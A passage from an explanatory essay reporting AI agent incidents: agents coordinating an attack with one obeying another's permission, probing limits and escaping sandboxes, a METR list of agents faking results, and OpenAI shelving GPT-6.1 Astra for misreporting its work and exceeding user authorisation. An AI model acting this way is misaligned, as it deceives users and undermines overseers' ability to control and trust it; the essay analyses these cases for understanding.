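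David Rein, a METR researcher, saw a hierarchy among the agents. Some waited when another told them to hold off, and one that had doubts about the attack went ahead after another gave it permission. As far as the published accounts show, agents gained this influence by having useful information or a plan, which resembles prestige more than dominance. They seem to have relied little on the power to punish, although one agent imposed a deadline on another.

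Capability alone doesn't explain which models took part. The internal research model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of it. OpenAI may have run fewer agents with Sol, so these shares aren't a fair comparison of the two models' inclinations. Greenblatt calls the internal model "highly-persistent", and OpenAI found that the agents most involved had used an enormous amount of reasoning. Attempts to probe the system's limits had also become more frequent during one of the internal model's training runs, and training had rewarded them.

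Greater ability did increase the damage. A weaker model equally inclined to cheat would have stayed in its sandbox because it couldn't get out. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, as Mother Jones reports. Her judgement concerns how far such behaviour could go and doesn't depend on what the agents wanted.

There have been other such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report of May 2026 that listed 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or leaving a test environment. It is unclear from the list whether the rate is rising, because nobody knows how many jobs the cases came from. Companies run far more agents than they did a year ago and watch them more closely,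 and either change would lengthen such a list even if agents behaved as before.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first.

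GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a job was finished, which OpenAI calls laziness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance keeping the model within limits against having it push through obstacles. Ability and misconduct rose together in this direct comparison between generations, but the press accounts give no rates, and a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

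The decision fits the view that training can give a model unwanted tendencies. Astra resembles the office agent that stopped asking permission because its developer rewarded finished tasks. The case is also compatible with instrumental convergence, since exceeding its authority could have helped Astra finish its work. It isn't evidence of a drive to dominate, because a model that uses an outside service without permission to complete a task has taken more power than its user gave it, but apparently for the user's task. The inaccurate reports are harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the published accounts whether the model was hiding what it had done or had described it badly.

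Pinker can also claim some support from the decision. He expected engineers to test their systems and fix what they found, and OpenAI did test this model and hold it back, at a commercial cost. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward better conduct. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did well on Gray Swan's tests, but those measured cheating, not whether the model stayed within its authority.
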